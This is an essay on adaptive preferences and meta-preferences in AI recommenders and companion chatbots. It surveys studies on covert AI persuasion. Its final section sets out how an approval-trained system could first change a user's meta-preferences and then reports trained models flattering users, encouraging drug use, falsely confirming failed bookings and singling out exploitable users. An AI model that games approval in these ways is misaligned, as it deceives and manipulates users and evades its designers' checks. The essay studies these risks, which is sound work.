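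In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make things worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though the informed Lonnie isn't ill and may not be thirsty. Similarly, a fully informed Mira could recommend Scrabble to the actual Mira without wanting to play it herself.

Lonnie's adviser needs only some facts about digestion, but Mira's needs to know what it is like to live with paraplegia after five years and what it would have been like to still be able to walk. David Sobel (1994) doubted that one person could know what very different lives are like, because some lives depend on not knowing about the others. His example is an Amish person who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. An adviser who remembers living in a city can't experience that life as the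 Amish person does. The same problem arises with Tomas's evenings, because an adviser who vividly remembers a good dinner with friends won't feel the calm that comes from having stopped thinking about them.

Sobel considered letting the adviser live each life in turn, with no memory of the others, and then restoring all the memories. But the adviser would have judged the lives differently while living them, and Sobel saw no good reason to expect a single trustworthy ranking at the end.

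Connie Rosati (1995) added that how a life feels depends on the character of the person living it. A shy man experiences a party differently from his outgoing brother. An adviser would need both characters to know both experiences firsthand, but nobody can be shy and outgoing in the same way at the same time. If the adviser changed enough to understand every life, they would be a stranger to the original person, and it would be unclear why that person should defer to them.

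### People who have lived twice

A former patient may be the closest real example of such an adviser. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings part of the bowel out through the abdomen, and waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse the operation. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 95 current patients, 100 former patients whose colostomies had been reversed, and 567 members of the public. All three groups valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off. Former patients gave much lower values than current patients, and about the same values as people who had never had a colostomy.

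Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients misremembered. They may have adjusted their memories to fit a theory, such as that life with a bag must have been awful. Other studies have found similar errors. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women recalled seven of ten aspects of their earlier condition as worse than they had reported at the time. Their scores for carrying on with work and everyday activities had averaged 72 out of 100, but the scores they recalled averaged 41. Smith, Jepson and colleagues (2008), in *Mispredicting and misremembering*, found that kidney patients' lives improved after a transplant, though by less than they had expected.

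Memory isn't always so poor. In *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs)*, people who had had a hip or knee replaced recalled their earlier health as only slightly worse than they had reported at the time, and the difference could have been due to chance.

A later study suggests another explanation for the colostomy result. Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Happily Hopeless*, followed 71 patients for six months after surgery. Thirty had a permanent colostomy or a similar operation, and 41 had one that surgeons might reverse. Patients placed their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Average scores were as follows:

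| | One week after leaving hospital | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Both groups had similar trouble with symptoms, but only those with no prospect of reversal adapted. Hope may have kept the others from settling into their new lives. The numbers are small, since only 33 patients gave usable ratings at both the beginning and the end, and nobody assigned them to the groups at random. (Which operation a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy.)

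Former patients all had colostomies that surgeons could reverse. If most of them spent their months with the bag waiting to be rid of it, they may never have adapted, and their low values could accurately reflect a bad time. They would then never have known the contented life that the current patients were rating, so even with good memories they would be poor advisers on whether to trust an adapted person.

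Current patients have also lived in both conditions, since nearly all of them presumably had years of normal bowel function before surgery, just as Mira spent years walking. Yet the two groups still disagree. They differ in which condition they are in now, and in whether they had to come to terms with the bag. Experience of both conditions evidently isn't enough to make people agree, at least people with ordinary memories.

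A defender of full information can reply that the ideal adviser would forget nothing. Perfect recall would expose a former patient's false memories. But even if she remembered exactly how little the bag had bothered her by the third year, she would still have to decide whether she had been calm because the bag was no great burden or because she had stopped expecting much.

### Which ideal?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to turn an actual person into an ideal one, that they may well lead to different values, and that the person's present values don't clearly pick one out. The order in which someone learns things could matter, just as a chance meeting or a book read at the right age can change the direction of a person's life. So two advisers could both know everything and still want different things for the same person.

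Some ways of informing people also change them. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether an ideal version of herself would read it. Her ideal self would read it if it counts as information but not if it counts as brainwashing, so what her ideal self concludes depends on how she classifies the book.

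Tomas's adviser faces the same choice about the chatbot. Full knowledge of Tomas's life seems to include knowing what two years of those conversations are like. But if living through them would make anyone prefer the chatbot, the adviser will prefer it too. An adviser without that experience would be just as partial, judging the evenings from outside like the members of the public who had never had a colostomy.

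Carlsmith considers letting people's own attitudes determine how those attitudes should be idealised. People's actual attitudes may conflict or be mistaken, and treating their views about idealisation procedures as decisive invites Watson's objection to Frankfurt, that higher-order desires have no special authority just because they are higher-order. Using their idealised attitudes instead would be circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best system.

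Carlsmith allows that the various ideal selves might agree on a lot. Hardly any version of Mira would want her to be in pain, and perhaps no version of Tomas would want him to have nobody to talk to. An observer has good reason to listen to the selves where they agree. If they disagree, Carlsmith thinks the person has to choose which of them to trust, and that choice partly creates who the person will be.

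### What better data could settle

A better study of colostomies would follow the same people before surgery, during the months or years with a bag, and after any reversal. Researchers would record their moods several times a day, ask for time trade-off values at each stage, and have them rate the same imaginary condition throughout. They could then check every forecast and memory against what the person had reported at the time. The most useful patients would be those who believed their colostomies were permanent, adapted to them, and later had an unexpected chance of reversal. If these people remembered their contentment accurately and still gave the colostomy a low value, bad memory and failure to adapt could no longer explain the former patients' answers.

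Nobody seems to have done anything comparable for people like Tomas. One could ask his friends how they think he feels at ten in the evening, ask him then, and see how accurate their guesses are. One could ask again after he had spent some months mostly with people. If his friends had only imagined his misery, that part of their case would fail.

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews the arguments about which group can value a condition most accurately. Patients are the better source on what a condition feels like now. But when two people agree on every fact about a life and weigh those facts differently, further measurement can't show that either is inaccurate. Tomas's friends might predict his mood perfectly and still think he had lost something by no longer wanting to see them. Mira's earlier self might have read and believed her entire diary for the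 fifth year and still have wanted to go on playing tennis.

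## Whether meta-preferences hold steady while feelings adapt

A machine can use Tomas's wish that he missed his friends to correct for his contentment only if the wish lasts after his feelings have adapted. Ashton and Franklin think that meta-preferences usually do last. They say meta-preferences can change but are more stable than preferences, which can shift from one moment to the next. For example, a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Ashton and Franklin make an exception for experiences that transform a person, such as chronic illness, and this would presumably cover Mira's injury.

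They support the general claim by citing Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a work of philosophy, and offer no data. Their example also compares an appetite that lasts an hour with a wish that may last for years. Tomas lost interest in his friends over two years, so we need to know what happens to a person's wishes over a period that long.

It may not be enough for the wish to be more stable than the feeling. In the earlier sums, contentment outweighed the wish for friends once Tomas's meta-preference fell from 3 to below 2. If the meta-preference lost 2 percent of its strength each month and nothing else changed, it would reach that point when

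$$3\times0.98^{t}=2,\qquad t\approx20\text{ months}$$

If it faded half as fast, the correction would last about 40 months. Tomas could easily go on using the chatbot for longer than that. (A meta-preference can also be stable for bad reasons. Friedman's homemaker may hold on to her principle because she learned it so early.)

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly meta-preferences fade. There is more evidence on whether people notice what changes their minds and on how they judge their past selves.

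### Reasons for a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only a third of the 120 swaps, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed odd, and in the other cases they explained a choice they hadn't made.

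They then chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. They repeated their original choice 93.3 percent of the time for ordinary pairs, but only 56.6 percent of the time for swapped ones. When they had missed the swap, the figure was 43.8 percent, so in most of these cases they now preferred the face they had first turned down. They may have been mistaken about their first choice, or they may have changed their minds on seeing the card. Either way, they gave sincere reasons for liking the face without mentioning the card trick.

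People can mistake altered answers for their own even on political questions, which probably matter more to them than which of two strangers is prettier. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this at a Swedish university in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve statements about health care, schools and the environment. Before the experimenter went over four of the answers with them, the software secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted 51.6 percent of the altered answers as their own.

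A few minutes later, they rated the same statements on paper. They had switched sides on 73 percent of the opinions whose alteration they had accepted. A week later, the figure was 41 percent, compared with 12 percent for opinions the software had left alone. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because people were better at catching changes to opinions they held confidently, so the opinions they let through may have been the most likely to change anyway. Across all the altered answers, including those participants corrected, the average shift was about 13 points on a 100-point scale at first and 5 points a week later.

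Half of the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the rest also had to explain it. Explaining made the immediate effect larger. Relative to opinions whose alteration participants had noticed, those whose alteration they accepted moved by about 17 points among people who only confirmed and 26 among those who explained. A second experiment with 232 people replicated these results. This complicates endorsement tests, because they tend to ask people to reflect and give reasons. If a researcher remarks that Tomas seems happy with his chatbot and asks him why, explaining may make him happier with it.

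These experiments concern first-order attitudes, and nobody asked the participants whether they wanted to hold the opinions they ended up with. But Christman and Colburn both ask how people would react if they understood what had shaped their desires, and the participants didn't know what had shaped their opinions. The results also suggest which meta-preferences might stay stable. People were most likely to notice changes to opinions that were both confident and extreme, so a lifelong wish to be a loyal friend could well survive. A wish that Tomas never considered until somebody asked him about it seems much easier to change.

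### Unnoticed help with writing

The software in Sweden gave people false reports of their own answers, but an AI writing assistant can shift opinions without doing that. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. For some of them, GPT-3, an early language model, suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for one side.

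In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of participants whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. This was an effect of 0.22 standard deviations, and an assistant critical of social media had a similar effect (0.19) in the other direction. Only 10 percent of participants whose own view matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 percent of those who disagreed with it. Those who disagreed were also less likely to think it had affected their argument (about 20 percent, compared with 34 percent).

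Studies with models newer than GPT-3 have found much the same. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools with an assistant whose suggestions favoured it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position it suggested than those of people who wrote unaided. About 30 percent accepted none of the suggested words, but their opinions shifted too. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect.

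In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance, so they could measure how each person's views changed. They warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither made the shift smaller. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The experiments measured only short-term effects, so the opinions may have returned to where they were within weeks.

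These opinions survived the warnings and debriefings, but the influence may still have been covert in Colburn's sense, because most participants denied that the assistant had affected them at all. Someone who hears that the tool is biased but assumes it works only on other people hasn't learned why they hold their own opinion. If Tomas thinks he is immune to flattery, telling him how the company tunes its chatbot won't show whether his attachment depends on his ignorance.

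Interviews suggest why people miss the influence. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, showed 19 people replays of their own writing sessions and asked what they had been thinking. The suggestions tended to arrive before the writers had worked out what to say, so they spent their time judging the assistant's ideas and building on them. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. The researchers also analysed 1,291 sessions and found that when the assistant raised a topic, it was much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text that people had accepted word for word. Tomas could likewise say truthfully that he chose to open the app every evening.

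People sometimes notice the influence, but noticing it may not be enough. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants recognised that an AI was fitting its argument to their personal circumstances, but still moved their rankings towards the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that AI summaries were the more influential of the sources people read about twice as often as people ranked them so. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that reading a general warning beforehand helped protect people from a model that tried to change their beliefs. Perhaps a warning works better when people can see that the AI is arguing with them than when they think it is helping them type.

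*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closest to testing endorsement. Participants chose a book, some with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles, and then decided whether to keep it or take a dollar instead. After learning the purpose of the experiment and which books were sponsored, they decided again. Among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points.

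A few people reversed their choice once they knew, and most of the effect on sales presumably remained. But a dollar isn't much of a reason to give up a book, and a person can keep the book while resenting the way the chatbot sold it. To measure a preference-change preference, the researchers would have had to ask whether people minded how the chatbot sold them the book.

### Flattering comparisons with the past

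People who can't say what changed them can still say whether they are better for it, but their answer may partly reflect a general tendency to think well of their present selves. In 2001, the psychologists Anne Wilson and Michael Ross found that people tend to rate their past selves below their present ones. In one of their studies, people looking back believed they had improved, even though the ratings they had given themselves at the time showed no improvement.

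People also expect to stay much as they are. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller experiment, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

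Wilson and Ross's results suggest that some of this gap might come from people exaggerating how much they had changed in the past. But when the researchers compared the personality answers with a survey that had followed people over time, people still seemed to underestimate how much they would change. The questions about values are closer to meta-preferences than the questions about bands, since they asked how much pleasure, success and security mattered to people as guiding principles, although a person can value security without having any opinion about their own desires. People's values also changed more than they expected.

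Both habits could inflate endorsement. If Tomas thinks he has improved no matter what has happened to him, he will probably approve of how he has changed. If he also expects to stay as he is, he may treat his present standards as final.

This tendency to approve makes disapproval more informative than approval, though approval is still some evidence. Suppose that 90 percent of people who have changed for the better approve of the change, and so do 75 percent of people who have changed for the worse. If an observer starts out undecided about Tomas and he approves, the chance that he changed for the better rises only from 50 to 55 percent. If he disapproves, the chance that he changed for the worse rises from 50 to 71 percent. The figures are invented, but any general tendency to approve will have a similar effect, which gives some support to Howard's suggestion that regret may be more reliable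 than contentment.

### Habits that people disown

People sometimes keep disapproving of things they have done for years. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app for setting daily limits on their own use of other apps. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but having the option reduced use of social media and other tempting apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use.

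Many of these people had presumably owned a smartphone for years, and they still wanted to use it less. If approval always adapted along with habits, they would have had no reason to set limits. But the study can't show how many other people once minded their phone use and no longer do, because someone who has come to accept four hours a day sets no limit, just like someone who never objected.

A voluntary limit on phone use is better evidence of a meta-preference than an opinion about fracking, but it isn't conclusive. A person might set one to get more sleep, without wanting to like their phone less. A phone habit may also be easier to disown than a loss, because the user sees the harm every week in late nights and unfinished work. Tomas gets fewer reminders of his loss over time because his friends have stopped inviting him.

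### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on people in roughly Tomas's position. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an AI model that differed in warmth. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers set the warmth by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a numerical pattern, in the model's internal activity. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in a relationship, while the coldest were formal and distant. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, was far smaller than the leading systems.

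Kirk and colleagues tested whether *liking*, the pleasure people take in something, would diverge from *wanting*, the drive to continue it. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, partly because people had tired of the warm versions and partly because they had grown to like the cold ones more.

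Over the same month, people became sadder each week at the end of their conversations. This *separation distress*, as the researchers called it, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Meanwhile, people came to feel less understood by the AI. At the end of the month, those who had talked with warm versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had just one conversation, the version they used made no clear difference to this inclination a month later.

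So on average liking and wanting diverged, though not for everyone. For 45.2 percent of participants both rose, and for 18.1 percent both fell. Another 13.8 percent came to like the AI more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0 percent wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Warmth accounted for only some of these cases. They estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters instead of politics.

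Distress rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so some of the "wanting" may have been ordinary sadness at saying goodbye. But participants didn't seem to gain much from the warm versions, which had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

These results conflict if we read feelings as evidence of value, as Armstrong does. People's growing sadness at the end of each conversation suggests that they valued the AI more and more, while their ratings of its company suggest the opposite. Asking people what they wanted to want might help. Someone who looks forward to the chatbot, enjoys it less each week and wishes they could leave it alone resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but someone with the same two trends who is happy to keep a familiar companion doesn't. Kirk and colleagues' main measures were first-order, so we can't tell how many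 of the 23 percent were of each kind.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports another series of experiments, in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they hadn't chosen the AI the first time. The researchers then ran a month-long study with OpenAI to see how daily conversations change such preferences. These are first-order preferences too. A participant might be pleased to have found a new source of comfort, or dismayed that they no longer thought of calling their sister.

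### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. A conversation might carry this risk if, for example, a user asks Claude to decide whether their partner is a bad person or to write every message they send on a dating app.

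Other Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 percent, than in those about software, at under 1 percent. (The ratings are approximate. More than 95 percent came within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.)

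Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a smaller share than average.

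In the researchers' cases of this last kind, users had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that the assistant had drafted, and regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They were disowning what they had done, not just complaining about the result, much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving. By contrast, most users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it and expressed no regret.

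The study doesn't show that people approve at the time and regret it later, because it doesn't compare the same person at two times. The conversations with high ratings and those with regret were mostly different conversations. The low ratings also resulted partly from the method, because the researchers often recognised a misaligned action by the user's regret, and a user who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs up. They could detect regret only if the user expressed it to Claude in the same conversation. They found regret or another sign of a misaligned action in 0.018 percent of conversations, and they consider their figures a lower bound.

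The comparison shows that approval can be high when people are being misled, at least until they notice, which is a problem for any system that learns from users' ratings. But a thumbs up is a first-order reaction to a conversation, and the user's meta-preferences may differ from it. For example, a user might enjoy having Claude take their side in every quarrel and still wish they didn't need it to.

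### Following a wish through adaptation

These studies asked people about a range of things, and few came close to a meta-preference:

| Study | What people judged or did | Meta-preference? |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Chose and rated faces | No |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Agreed or disagreed with policies | No |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Gave a view of social media | No |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Gave views on public issues | No |
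| Bhat and colleagues | Described how they had written an essay | No |
| *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* | Kept or returned a book, knowing about the persuasion | No, but an informed choice |
| Wilson and Ross | Compared past and present selves | No, but a judgment of how they had changed |
| Quoidbach and colleagues | Reported or predicted changes in personality, values and tastes | No, though the values come closer |
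| Allcott and colleagues | Limited their own phone use | Probably, in many cases |
| Kirk and colleagues | Rated an AI and their sadness at leaving it | No |
| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Chose between an AI and a human | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | Rated conversations; some regretted their actions | Only where users disowned an action |

None of these studies recorded people's wishes about a feeling before it changed and then tracked both the wish and the feeling. A study could do this by recruiting people who were about to start using a companion chatbot and randomly giving half of them a plain assistant instead. Before they started, researchers would ask three questions, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. How much do you miss your friends when you haven't seen them for a while? How much would you mind if you stopped missing them? How much would you mind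 if you stopped because of a company's efforts to keep you talking to a chatbot?

They should ask these questions twice, a week apart, before handing out the chatbots. Someone who would mind at 80 one Monday and at 35 the next may not have a stable meta-preference, and may be making up an answer to an odd question, as most of us would. Armstrong's machine would still record a number and use it to adjust the person's other preferences. Other people have probably wanted to be better friends, or to stop smoking, for most of their adult lives. Nobody knows how many meta-preferences are of each kind, and we could infer little about Tomas's from the average stability of them all.

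The researchers would then repeat the questions every month or two for at least a year. Answering repeatedly could itself affect the results. Someone asked every month whether they would mind losing interest in their friends may well call one of them, and Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that explaining an attitude can strengthen it. One group should therefore answer only at the beginning and the end. Everyone would then try to recall their first answers before seeing them, which would show whether they knew that their wishes had changed.

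Suppose the first score, for missing friends, fell from 70 to 30 among chatbot users but stayed at 70 in the other group. If the second score stayed at 80 in both groups, Ashton and Franklin would be right about this case, and a machine could use the wish to correct the feeling. If the second score fell to 35 among chatbot users, asking them whether they minded would give false reassurance. If it fell to 65, the wish would still be useful, but the researchers would need to follow people for longer to find out when it stopped being useful. The third score might change differently from the other two, since a person who no longer minds losing interest in friends may still object to a company having arranged it.

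Parts of such a study already exist. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants and took measurements before, during and after four weeks of use. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed people a year after a five-week experiment in which they used AI for social and emotional purposes. The survey covered loneliness, dependence on AI and the harm people thought AI had done them, mainly to predict problematic use. A survey like that could easily ask whether people minded their own attachment, but they would also need to have been asked before the experiment, for comparison.

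Researchers can't ask people like Mira beforehand, because nobody knows who is about to have an accident. But they could ask patients waiting for a permanent colostomy whether they hope to stop minding the bag. Most would probably say yes. Their later contentment would then be what they had wanted, and it wouldn't matter much whether they remembered wanting it.

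## What happens when an AI system is rewarded for endorsement

Tomas's wish that he missed his friends might fade simply because he stops thinking about it. But suppose the company had to show that users approved of how its chatbot had changed them, and trained the chatbot to win that approval. The chatbot would score better if the wish faded sooner.

Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to respect meta-preferences, but they concede that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the preferences with the user's approval. They don't know how easy this would be. Armstrong saw a similar danger when a machine chooses the questions, because it can influence which meta-preferences people endorse. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described the general problem. An agent that is still learning its values also acts on its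 current ones, which gives it a motive to manipulate what it learns.

### Changing the meta-preference first

Suppose a recommender earns 3 points for each month in which a user has a profitable taste, such as one for celebrity gossip. Its designers want it to respect meta-preferences, so they deduct 5 points for each month in which the user has the taste and disapproves of it. Getting a disapproving user hooked on gossip therefore earns −2 points a month, while leaving the user alone earns 0, so the deduction seems to work.

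But the recommender could first spend two months making the user less ashamed of gossip, perhaps by recommending essays against snobbery. Suppose each of those months costs it 2 points, because the essays aren't much fun. The user then stops disapproving, and every later month earns the full 3 points. Over $H$ months the plan earns

$$-2\times2+3(H-2)=3H-10$$

which is −1 over three months and 2 over four.

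| Plan | 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change the taste at once | −6 | −8 | −24 |
| Change the meta-preference, then the taste | −1 | 2 | 26 |
| The same two-stage plan, scored by the meta-preference the user had at the start | −6 | −8 | −24 |

A larger deduction wouldn't help. If the designers raised it from 5 points to 500, the system would lose heavily by changing the taste at once, but the two-stage plan would score exactly what it did before, because it never triggers the deduction. The user's main protection is that the meta-preference may be hard to change. If changing it took ten months with the same monthly loss, the system would gain from the plan only over 17 months or more.

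Scoring disapproval by a meta-preference recorded at the start removes the incentive, since the plan then loses points however long it runs. But this also ignores honest changes of mind. A user might decide, after a long talk with a friend, that gossip is harmless fun. The recommender would still lose 5 points a month for the old disapproval, so it would go on withholding the gossip. (This is a mild case of lock-in.)

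### What training on approval produces

A real system wouldn't have to work out such a plan. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever came before a high score, so it could strengthen the habit of making people more agreeable even if nobody intended it.

Something like this already happens with flattery. Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which replies people will rate highly. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models learn to give higher scores to replies that mirror the user's views, and training then makes the language model agree with users even more. Larger models flatter more, which the survey attributes to their skill at inferring what the user already thinks.

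In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one of four settings, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, a chatbot's booking tool failed, but the user couldn't see the failure. The other two settings covered political questions and advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.

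The model behaved well at first, with a few exceptions in the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had gone through, and agreed with political views, however extreme. When only 2 percent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful encouragement, although it made the model look safer on the tests.

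The advice setting is closest to the recommender's two-stage plan. The chatbot's first message could influence whether a user tried something harmful, and users who tried it had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. But the researchers had programmed the simulated users to have a good time, and they call this part unrealistic.

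In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a chatbot on the approval of real users. They used a million conversations to build a reward model that predicted when a user would react to a message with a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave predicted hearts alongside helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned live users to them. Each version received at least a million prompts.

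| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts therefore began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. A chatbot rewarded for endorsement might similarly learn to ask for it at the end of a good evening. Hearts are rare, so the 28 percent rise is only about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Among the most common uses, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the sort of thing Tomas uses his chatbot for.

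*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned 15 generations of its social chatbots to keep people engaged. In week-long trials with live users, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, with depth of engagement rising by up to 19.4 percent. The exception was version 12, which reduced depth of engagement by 2.9 percent, even though the reward model favoured its replies 70.7 percent of the time on user conversations, more often than for the successful versions. Nie and colleagues concluded that their tuning had led the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored unreliably.

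Meta could discover this because it can count how much people use a chatbot. If the goal had been for users to endorse their new tastes on reflection, Meta couldn't have found the mistake from a week of usage figures.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies, as users' ratings seemed to. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies, for example by asking the assistant to settle a question of values for the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and a standard reward model picked from them. Having more replies to choose from did not reduce the rate of disempowering ones, or raise it much. This is less worrying than the users' ratings, but the reward model did little to prevent disempowering replies.

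None of this research shows that training on approval changed anyone's meta-preferences. Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and the two Meta teams measured reactions and engagement without asking people what they wanted to want. Sharma and colleagues found no evidence that Claude had actually distorted anyone's value judgments, but their method would have missed any case where the user didn't notice or didn't say so.

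The experiments show that a system trained on approval can learn easy ways to get it, including some that its designers didn't want. Changing people's meta-preferences may or may not be easy. Han and colleagues could have gathered some evidence by asking users in each group, before and after the trial, whether they would mind coming to rely on the chatbot.

### Evidence from before the system arrived

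In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests that a machine study the person's behaviour over the previous year. This would remove the gossip recommender's incentive in the same way as recording the meta-preference at the start, because the recommender cannot change what the user's reward function was in the past.

It is difficult to keep the data both recent and free of the chatbot's influence. When a chatbot is released, the previous year's messages contain none of its influence, but a year later, the previous year's messages contain a lot of it. If the designers keep using the messages from before the release, the chatbot will serve an increasingly outdated version of the user, but if they keep switching to the latest year's messages, the chatbot will influence the data used to judge it.

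Companies also replace their models often. A new version of Tomas's chatbot couldn't have influenced what he wrote last year, but the old version could have. If the company trained both versions to win the same approval, the new one would benefit from any changes the old version had made to his meta-preferences. To avoid this, the data would have to predate every system trained to win that approval, which for a recommender could mean going back to someone's childhood.

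### Counting only first reactions

Past behaviour leaves many meta-preferences unknown, so Armstrong also looked for a way to ask about them without leading people to an answer. *One-step hypothetical preferences* considers short prompts that would make a person think about something and judge it, such as a friend's question, an email or an item on television. For each prompt, the machine estimates how the person would react if it were the first such prompt in a short period, perhaps a week. These *one-step hypotheticals* can raise matters the person has never considered, such as whether a surviving tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Armstrong keeps them short and counts only first reactions, so that the machine has little power to change the values it is trying to learn.

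Two short questions can still get different answers. Tomas might say yes to "Would you mind if you stopped missing your friends?" and no to "Would you mind depending less on other people?" Armstrong expects such contradictions and thinks their pattern is informative. A machine that considers many wordings can't simply use the most favorable one, but it still has to decide how to interpret the answers together.

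In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines someone pricing a small violin. Their hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the description includes the word "handmade". A machine has to decide whether the person's evening self is the most representative, and whether they care about handmade things or just like the sound of the word. Armstrong would consult the person's meta-preferences on these questions, which is harder if the uncertain answers are themselves about meta-preferences.

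He thinks that in practice a machine could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted any further answers. A commenter on the post wondered whether the first answers might be the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually improve when they think for longer. This is a serious objection for endorsement tests, which often need a considered answer. Colburn's test, for example, depends on how Tomas would feel once he understood what the company had done, which nobody can explain in one short question.

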